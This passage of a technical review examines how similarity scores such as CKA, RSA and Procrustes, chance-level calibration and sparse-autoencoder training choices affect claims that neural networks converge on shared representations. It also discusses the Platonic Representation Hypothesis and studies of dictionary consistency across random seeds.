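Researchers do not ordinarily train networks to manipulate CKA, and Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit it. Their experiment shows that CKA can change without a corresponding change in behaviour, but it does not measure how often this happens. Other scores have similar weaknesses. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, point out that a network can keep another network's solution intact and add unrelated activity in its spare dimensions. This activity can push CKA, RSA and linear predictivity (predicting the new network from the original) arbitrarily close to 0.

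### Looking for an outside standard

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) wanted to rely less on intuition when choosing among scores, and named "too many researcher degrees of freedom" as one danger. They reasoned that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do, and to no others.

Their first test compared copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, trained with different seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer in its own network. CKA did better because it could distinguish layer 7 of the other copy from layers 4 and 10 of the same copy.

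In the second test, they deleted directions of activity from BERT's last layer, starting with those that varied least. They recorded the point at which each similarity score changed more than it would with a new random seed. To measure the damage, they trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining activity. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

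| Score | Directions deleted before the score registered it | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA misses so much because the directions with the most variance dominate it. Suppose a layer has one direction with a standard deviation of 10 and 99 directions with a standard deviation of 1. Deleting all 99 removes about half of the variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.995.

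The first test is a problem for universality studies, because someone who prefers CKA for rating networks with different seeds as alike has already assumed part of what such a study is supposed to find out. Yet Ding and colleagues found that copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds varied widely in accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. PWCCA tracked these differences best, with a rank correlation of 0.57 against 0.46 for CKA. When the main difference was layer depth, CKA came first. In the hardest tests, which varied the seeds of both pre-training and fine-tuning, no score had a correlation above 0.25. Procrustes usually did nearly as well as the best score, so it is a reasonable default if a study can report only one.

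*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity scores, calls this approach grounding by prediction and contrasts it with grounding by design, in which researchers assemble groups of models that ought to be similar within each group and different between groups. Wu and colleagues took the second approach in 2025 with 35 image models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. For each score they computed

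$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{within}} - \mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma^2_{\text{within}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between}})}}$$

which compares the average similarity within families to the average between them, in units of the typical spread. In a follow-up that covered more scores, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, reported a $d'$ of 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes, 2.09 for linear predictivity, 1.55 for PWCCA and 1.02 for SVCCA. In general, the more differences a score treats as irrelevant, the worse it separates the families.

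Whether a high $d'$ is desirable depends on the claim. The test assumes that families differ, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may really converge. A researcher who picks RSA for its high $d'$ is using a score that readily detects differences between architectures, while one who picks SVCCA will tend to find that architectures matter little. Both researchers could be right if the families hold similar linearly readable information but arrange their inputs differently.

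The follow-up also proposes fusing several scores. For each score, the method builds a network that links every model to its five most similar neighbours. It then blends these networks repeatedly, so that links supported by several scores grow stronger and the others fade. The fused score has a $d'$ of 12.42. That figure probably overstates the gain, because a procedure that strengthens shared links will tend to sharpen clusters by construction. Fusion also adds settings, such as the number of neighbours. Wu and colleagues recommend it for finding broad groupings, but not as a replacement for the individual scores, because researchers need those to see in what respects models are similar.

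The choice of similarity score can reverse a universality finding. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tests 14 models on the same 75 behaviours to see whether more capable pairs of models represent them more similarly, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests they should. Over the 91 pairs, the rank correlation between capability and similarity was 0.68 with RSA, 0.40 with mutual nearest neighbours and −0.38 with CKA. A researcher who used only RSA would have reported convergence that CKA does not show.

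### Vowels as a test with a known answer

All of these tests vary the score and keep the inputs fixed. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, varied both, using vowels because they knew in advance how these should be arranged. Phoneticians place vowels on a plane whose axes are the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which reflect the height and backness of the tongue. Ordinary signal processing can measure these resonances from a recording without using any of the models under test, so the distances between vowels on the plane provide an external reference, although these measurements have errors of their own.

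Khaous and Wisniewski used recordings in fifteen languages, which have between 5 and 28 vowel categories, and compared twenty-seven representations of the sound:

- eight pre-trained speech and audio models
- four neural audio codecs, which are networks that compress sound
- three sets of spectral features, which a fixed formula computes without any learning
- the raw resonance measurements
- nine untrained networks
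- an image model that received pictures of the sound at two frame rates.

For each language and representation, they averaged all instances of a vowel into one vector, computed the distances between vowels, and used RSA to compare these with the reference distances. The untrained networks had a median score of 0.50, the spectral features 0.85 and the pre-trained models 0.90, while the reference compared with itself scored almost exactly 1. The pre-trained models therefore scored about 0.05 higher than the spectral features, which come from a fixed formula. That is a tenth of the difference between an untrained network's score and a perfect one.

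They then tested how much this advantage depends on which vowels an analyst includes. They drew 500 random subsets of the 28 English categories at each of several sizes, and compared one speech model with one set of spectral features. With five vowels, the speech model led by 0.0545 on average. But two analysts who each drew five vowels at random would report leads that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average lead. If the leads followed a bell curve, the spectral features would be ahead in about a third of the subsets. Some random subsets are unlike the vowels of any real language, but restricting the draws to subsets about as spread out as real inventories removed only a fifth of the variation.

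The average lead stayed between 0.054 and 0.059 as the number of vowels rose from 5 to 28, but the standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.144 with 5 vowels to 0.023 with 20. Larger sets therefore give some protection against an unlucky selection, though part of the improvement is automatic, because any two sets of 20 drawn from 28 share at least 12 vowels.

### Choices that shift all systems and choices that shift some

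Khaous and Wisniewski separate two effects of an analytic choice. If the choice changes the score of system $i$ by $\delta_i$, the common effect is the average of the $\delta_i$, and the differential effect is their variance across systems. A choice that adds 0.05 to every score has only a common effect, so every comparison between systems stays the same. If it instead adds 0.02 to a system that scored 0.80 and 0.10 to one that scored 0.75, the second system overtakes the first.

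Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 broader categories raised scores by 0.077 on average, but by 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. It also reduced a strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224. Linguists disagree about how finely to divide vowels, so an analyst could defend either set of categories.

The rule for admitting recordings also affected some results more than others. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their resonances are hard to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds. In Polish, the only language in which the spectral features were ahead, their lead fell from 0.047 to 0.002. They had predicted that the filter would do the most damage where it most distorted the mix of vowels, a distortion that can be measured without recomputing scores.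 But the correlation between damage and distortion across the fifteen languages was only 0.118. Analysts therefore have to rerun the comparison with different filters to find out whether such a filter matters.

Khaous and Wisniewski regard common effects as a nuisance that doesn't change conclusions. That is right for comparative claims, such as that one model resembles a reference more than another does, but many universality claims are absolute. If a study reports that two networks have highly similar representations based on a CKA of 0.9, a choice that raises every score by 0.1 matters a great deal, even if it never changes a ranking. The raw score also depends on layer width and on whether the researcher picked the best-matching pair of layers, which is a reason to compare it with a chance baseline.

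### When the inputs matter more than the score

In the vowel study, the choice of score made little difference to the main result. With each score rescaled so that an untrained network is 0% and a perfect match is 100%, the advantage of pre-training was 9.4% with RSA, 8.7% with CKA and 6.7% with Procrustes. The choice of which 14 English vowels to compare made a larger difference, as the advantage changed by 10.7% between draws at the 25th and 75th percentiles.

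Rankings behaved differently. The table gives the rank correlation between the rankings of the representations in English before and after one change to the analysis. The last column leaves out the untrained networks and the image model.

| Change | All 27 representations | The 16 without controls |
|---|---|---|
| Another draw of 20 vowels | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Another draw of 14 vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 |
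| Procrustes instead of RSA | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Another draw of 5 vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 |

Switching the score changed the ranking more than switching the vowels did when there were 14 or more vowels, but much less when there were only five. Sets that small are realistic, since Spanish has only five vowel categories in these data. The scores also agreed much better when the comparison included untrained networks, which are distinguishable from trained ones on any score. The choice of score therefore matters less for coarse questions, such as whether training helps at all, than for ranking models that are all fairly good.

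Rankings of models also changed little when Khaous and Wisniewski changed the duration filter or the way they computed distances, with correlations above 0.92. For rankings of languages, the same two changes gave correlations between 0.43 and 0.79, so a claim that speech models represent one language better than another could depend on either setting.

The paper's subtitle, "What You Compare Beats How You Compare It", is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. The results about vowel selection come from English alone, because no other language in the sample had enough categories. Their uncertainty intervals reflect repeated draws within English, while those for most other choices reflect differences between languages, so the two are hard to compare. Part of the finding applies only when each row of the table pools many inputs into a category. In most comparisons of language models,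 each row is a single token or text, so researchers have no categories to choose. They still have to decide which inputs to include, and first tokens and punctuation are the obvious ones to test with and without.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, describe conditions under which the choice of score should not matter. They prove that if a linear map exactly relates two networks at two adjacent layers, the individual units that the task requires must also match, apart from their order and scale. A loose score such as linear predictivity and a strict one that compares units would then agree. The theorem guarantees matches only for the minimum number of units that the task requires at that layer, so if a task needs 100 units and the layer has 400, only a quarter are guaranteed to match. Large networks usually have more units than a task requires, so a high score on a loose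 measure is weak evidence that their individual units match. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) repeats its RSA analyses with Procrustes and linear predictivity to test whether its conclusions hold under other definitions of alignment.

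## Setting the score that chance alone would give

The chance baseline is the score a similarity measure gives when the things compared are unrelated. For linear CKA, this baseline depends on the number of neurons and inputs. Pure noise scores roughly 0.80 when each layer has 4,096 neurons and the researcher uses 1,024 inputs, but only 0.07 with 768 neurons and 10,000 inputs. A CKA of 0.6 would therefore be below chance in the first case and well above it in the second.

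### Why wide networks look alike

Suppose that every entry in the activation tables $X$ and $Y$ is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Both networks have $d$ neurons and receive $n$ inputs. The columns already average about zero, so centring changes little, and the chance score follows from the similarity tables $K$ and $L$:

1. A diagonal entry $K_{ii}$ is the dot product of an activation with itself. It is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is close to $d$.
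2. An off-diagonal entry $K_{ij}$ is a sum of $d$ products of unrelated numbers. It averages 0, and its square averages $d$.
3. In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products $K_{ij}L_{ij}$ cancel out on average. This leaves $n$ diagonal products of about $d^2$ each, or $nd^2$ in total.
4. In the denominator, the squares of $K$ add up to about $nd^2$ from the diagonal and $n^2d$ from the rest, or $nd(n+d)$. The same holds for $L$.

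$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

The whole numerator comes from comparing each input with itself, so it is not evidence that the networks arrange different inputs similarly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives a formula for layers of different widths that is equivalent to the square root of the product of the two layers' values of $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, layers of 768 and 4,096 neurons would score about 0.59 by chance.

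In real layers, a few directions usually carry most of the variance. The same derivation then gives roughly $D/(n+D)$, where $D$ is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, a layer with 4,096 neurons but a $D$ of 100 would score about 0.09 by chance, not the 0.80 calculated from its width. Measuring the chance score is therefore safer than calculating it from the width.

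Width also inflates CKA when two networks are related. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves this for networks that share part of their signal. Even if CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, it approaches 1 as the layers get wider while the number of inputs stays fixed.

Other scores have different chance levels. For mutual nearest neighbours with $n$ inputs, each of an input's $k$ neighbours in one network has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other. The expected overlap is therefore $k/(n-1)$ whatever the networks' width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, RSA also stayed near zero for noise, while PWCCA approached its maximum once the width reached the number of inputs.

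### Removing the diagonal

Debiased CKA corrects the bias within the calculation by setting the diagonals of both similarity tables to zero and adjusting the centring to allow for the missing entries. Its scores can range from −1 to 1 and average about 0 for unrelated networks.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with random tables of 10 to 250,000 columns. According to their formula, raw CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed at zero.

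They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people viewing the same images. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that each image was paired with the response to a different one. For functional MRI, raw CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one, and for magnetic recordings the two scores were the same. Debiased CKA showed a small similarity for functional MRI and none for magnetic recordings. Someone who looked only at raw CKA could have concluded that the classifiers resembled both kinds of recording.

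### Why deep networks look alike

Debiasing does not correct for searching over layers. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 10-layer networks have 100 pairs of layers, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average for 100 pairs and about 3.2 for 1,024.

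Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still grows with depth. Mamba's extra layers gave it a similar advantage in Wang and colleagues' study. Larger models are usually wider and deeper, so a chart of raw similarity against model size can slope upwards even if the models are not converging.

### Calibrating the maximum by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring what the whole procedure yields when the inputs do not match:

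1. Score every pair of layers and record the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in the second network, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Score every pair of layers again and record the new maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 500 times.
5. Pool the real maximum with the shuffled ones and find the 95th percentile, $\tau$.
6. Report the calibrated score:

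$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

Shuffling preserves each network's width, depth and spread of activations, and destroys only the correspondence between inputs. Shuffling each layer separately would also destroy the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so the search would seem to have more independent chances of a high score than it does.

The formula sets any score at or below the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect match at 1. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, as does a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.07. The procedure also gives a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffles that scored at least $T_{\text{obs}}$, divided by one plus the total number of shuffles.

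The result depends on whether researchers calibrate before or after taking the maximum. In a simulation with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues varied the depth of both networks from 2 to 128 layers. The highest raw CKA rose with depth. It also rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, but not when they calibrated the maximum itself. The method works for any score and takes little compute for CKA, because a shuffle only reorders a table that the researcher has already computed. For one pair of layers, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

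The guarantee holds only if the inputs are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. Tokens from the same text are not interchangeable, because they share a topic and style. Shuffling them individually would probably set the threshold too low, so a study of tokens should shuffle whole texts or otherwise preserve the grouping.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after calibration

Calibrating similarity scores against chance changed the evidence for the best-known claim that networks converge, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between images and text, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and matching captions to language models, and took the highest similarity over all pairs of layers. More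 capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

Gröger and colleagues repeated this test with 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairs of models. Layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs, so chance scores could differ greatly between models. For each score, they correlated the language models' capability with their similarity to the vision models. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 pairs.

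| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in shared neighbours remained almost unchanged after calibration. Gröger and colleagues write that global convergence "largely disappears", which fits debiased CKA better than linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. Even debiased CKA had a correlation of 0.65 before calibration, probably because debiased scores vary around zero by chance and the search over layers selects the highest values.

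All 204 pairs had global and local scores significantly above the shuffled baseline. The pictures and captions therefore have related arrangements across the whole set, but there is little evidence that this relation strengthens as models improve.

A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, although it depends on local structure. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those inputs are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and presented it as a weaker form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks with identical geometry would also have identical neighbours.

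### Is the difference local or about distance?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast between their results.

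To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. For $n$ inputs, the tree always has $n-1$ links, and the score is the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score generally rose with capability after calibration, as shared neighbours did.

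They then made both scores sensitive to distance. Each shared link counts for

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{t}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and a smaller $t$ demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of each original score remained on average.

| $t$ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
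|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter rule has to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. Their better evidence is that the upward trend with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scales, but much less on the distances between inputs. Local and global scores differed mainly under the strictest rules. With $t = 0.001$, all 204 pairs beat the shuffled baseline on neighbours, but only 85.3% did on trees. With $t = 0.0001$, 89.7% beat it on neighbours and 40.2% on trees.

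However, the tree score is only partly a measure of global structure. The tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The high rank correlation between the tree and neighbour scores, 0.968 across the 204 pairs, is therefore unsurprising. Comparing the order of distances among widely separated inputs would test global convergence more directly.

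Despite the dispute, both studies found that more capable models share more neighbours after calibration, and that agreement on exact distances holds up much less well. Researchers who report convergence should therefore say whether they mean neighbours or distances.

### What a shuffled baseline leaves open

Beating shuffled inputs shows only that some relationship exists, and it may come from the inputs rather than from anything the networks have learned. The untrained networks in Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel study partly matched the phonetic reference because random weights keep similar sounds somewhat close together. Extreme inputs such as first tokens can also create a relationship. Shuffling stops them from being paired with each other, so the real pairing easily beats the baseline.

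Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero when two unrelated random networks processed the same inputs. But those inputs were Gaussian noise, which, unlike text and images, has no clusters or categories for the networks to preserve.

Different baselines exclude different explanations:

| Baseline | What a clear win over it rules out | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Width, sample size and layer search as the whole explanation | Whether the similarity comes from training or from the inputs |
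| Randomly mixed neurons, as in Gurnee and colleagues' study | Similarity that arbitrary mixes of neurons would also have | Whether the matched neurons affect the output in the same way |
| Networks with random weights | Structure that the text and architecture supply without training | Which learned features the networks share |
| SAEs with random directions | Success that comes from having a large dictionary | Whether the latents are the features that the network uses |

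The last two are the most relevant to claims about SAE latents, and researchers have tested both.

### SAEs on networks that never learned anything

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they compared the trained model with three randomised versions:

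- the model as it was before its first training step
- a model whose weights were all replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input.

They also ran a noise control, which gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred. The word "cat" would have a different vector each time it appeared, so no latent could learn to detect it.

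To score the latents, they sampled 100 from each SAE and had a language model write an explanation of each from text that activated it. The language model then saw new examples with some tokens highlighted and used the explanation to judge whether the highlighting was correct. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored visibly higher. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones.

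Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks can yield readable latents because the text already has the kind of structure SAEs look for. If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$ where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$. The directions change, but the same few features are present. Another possible explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small simulations.

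However, the latents differed in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract features. In randomised models it stayed low, meaning most latents responded to one token or a handful.

Two random networks that read the same text could both have latents for the same tokens, and a universality study that matches latents by their activations would count these as shared features. Wang and colleagues' best matches between Pythia and Mamba were mostly latents for single tokens, so some of their average correlation of 0.74 might also appear between two randomised models. Running the same comparison on such a pair would show how much.

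### A benchmark where training does matter

*SAEBench* (2025) gives a partly different answer. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, using 100 million tokens. One set used the fully trained model and the other the model before its first training step.

The SAEs from the trained model did much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. They also did much better at removing an unwanted association, such as gender, from a classifier meant to predict profession. They were only slightly better on automated explanations, and they did worse on a test of whether different concepts have separate latents. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into that last result, since the test measures changes in accuracy from different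 starting points.

The same warning applies to some of the favourable results. A classifier using the entire activation reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one, so part of the SAEs' advantage arises because these concepts are easier to read from a trained network by any method. But the SAEs added little on the random model, where they did about as well as individual activation entries or worse.

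The two studies are compatible. Both found that automated explanations barely distinguish trained from random networks, although they tested this in different ways. Tests for a specific concept distinguish them much better, so in a universality study, checking whether matched latents identify the same concept would be more informative than checking whether each has a readable explanation.

### SAEs that keep their random directions

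A second control keeps the trained network and restricts what the SAE can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. One baseline froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and another froze the encoder directions at theirs. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

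The table gives the share of variance that the SAEs reconstructed and a causal editing score. The editing test swaps latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others. The two columns come from different SAE designs, and the editing scores cover a range of settings.

| SAE | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
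| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues report that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. On these two tests, only the soft-frozen version does, and the fully frozen versions do clearly worse. The soft-frozen version's directions are not really random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction that training favours. In a layer with 2,304 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

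Results for automated explanations were similar. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. In sparse probing with a single latent, however, even the frozen decoder matched the fully trained SAE at one setting, with both at 0.70, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The probe uses the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, so some will do well by luck, just as some pair of layers will when a researcher searches every pair.

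Korznikov and colleagues also tested fully trained SAEs on artificial data. They built activations with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them present at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were features. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If real SAEs behave the same way, two dictionaries could have a high shared fraction because they agree on common features, even though both miss most of the rare ones.

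## Training the dictionaries: seed, architecture, width and sparsity

The seed alone can change which latents an SAE learns, so comparing dictionaries from two models mixes differences between the models with differences introduced by SAE training. In Wang and colleagues' study of Pythia and Mamba, even new SAEs trained on the same Pythia model reached a mean best correlation of only 0.81. How much the seed matters depends on the SAE's design, width, sparsity and training length, and studies disagree about which designs are most consistent.

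### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. The activations came from the output of the sixth MLP, a block that processes each token separately within a layer. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose had to match them:

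1. Compute the cosine between every encoder row in one SAE and every encoder row in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
2. Do the same for the decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%.

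Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. Latents found under more seeds tended to have better explanations, but some unmatched ones were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the model's features.

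If SAEs trained this way share only 42% of their latents across two seeds on one model, and 30% across two models, then the cross-model overlap is 71% of the same-model overlap. A universality study therefore needs to report both figures, because the same-model overlap changes how one should read the cross-model one.

Paulo and Belrose also varied the training settings. Wider dictionaries overlapped less across seeds, as did TopK SAEs with more active latents, while longer training increased the overlap. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that SAEs trained from different seeds shared more than 90% of their latents.

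Using the same seed can also create agreement between SAEs. Balagansky and colleagues matched latents across neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's widely used collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 models. But members of the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. If latent 500 starts with the same random direction in two layers, it may learn the same feature in both, whereas SAEs with different seeds might have divided the activations differently. Paulo and Belrose think the successful matching probably depends on the shared seed. Researchers who reuse public dictionaries should check how their creators set the seed.

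### A study that found high consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They scored each pair of dictionaries by the average absolute cosine between decoder directions after one-to-one matching:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $F$ is the number of latents and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, the highest of seven designs on both models. Standard ReLU SAEs scored lowest on both, with 0.47 and 0.57. Paulo and Belrose had found that TopK SAEs were less consistent than ReLU ones, so the two studies' results differ on which of these designs is more consistent and on the overall level of consistency.

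| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Share of latents with the same partner by encoder and decoder, and both cosines at least 0.7 | Mean decoder cosine over all pairs |
| Main result on Pythia-160M | 42% | 0.82 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream (the running total that layers add to) after layer 8 |
| Width | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
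| Settings | Fixed, then varied one at a time | For each design, whichever setting in a sweep had the highest PW-MCC |
| ReLU against TopK | Compared on GPT-2 | Compared on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B |

Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect TopK SAEs to be consistent. They prove that two dictionaries must match, up to order and scale, if both reconstruct the activations perfectly with at most $k$ active latents and different sparse combinations of latents always produce different activations. The theorem requires a suitable set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ activations, which is about $10^{133}$ for $F = 16{,}384$ latents and $k = 20$. Real SAEs also have reconstruction errors, so the theorem does not guarantee consistency in practice.

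Song and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 16 known features, three of them present at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. But the TopK SAEs had $k$, the number of features they activate per input, set to the true number, which nobody knows for a language model. When Song and colleagues varied $k$ in another experiment, recovery was best at the true number.

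### What could explain the conflict

The different scores explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by cosine, and 13,640 of 16,383 pairs were above 0.58. At most 83% could therefore pass a cutoff of 0.7, and at least about 54% must pass for the average to reach 0.82. Both figures are higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, although their rule also requires the encoders to agree, which would exclude some of these pairs.

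The narrower dictionary could account for some of the remaining gap, since Paulo and Belrose found that narrower SAEs overlap more, though the shorter training should have had the opposite effect. The way Song and colleagues chose settings also matters, because their best TopK setting on Pythia-160M was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, and Paulo and Belrose found that fewer active latents increase overlap. Song and colleagues chose settings by the consistency score, which is reasonable given their aim of showing that high consistency is achievable. But the resulting 0.82 does not estimate the consistency of TopK SAEs tuned for other purposes.

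These choices do not explain why the ranking of designs reversed, because Song and colleagues tuned the ReLU SAEs by the same score. The best ReLU setting on Pythia-160M was also at the edge of its sweep, with the strongest sparsity penalty tested, so a stronger one might have raised the score further.

Dead latents are a more likely explanation. They stop activating during training, so their decoder directions stay close to random and match nothing. Song and colleagues note that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had more dead latents on Pythia-160M, and that these lowered the scores. Suppose 40% of a ReLU dictionary is dead, with an average cosine of 0.1, and the living latents average 0.9. The dictionary would score 0.58, even though its living latents are very consistent. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) deals with this by excluding latents whose encoder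 and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.1 or less. It also reports the mean highest cosine, the share of latents above 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose's stricter shared fraction.

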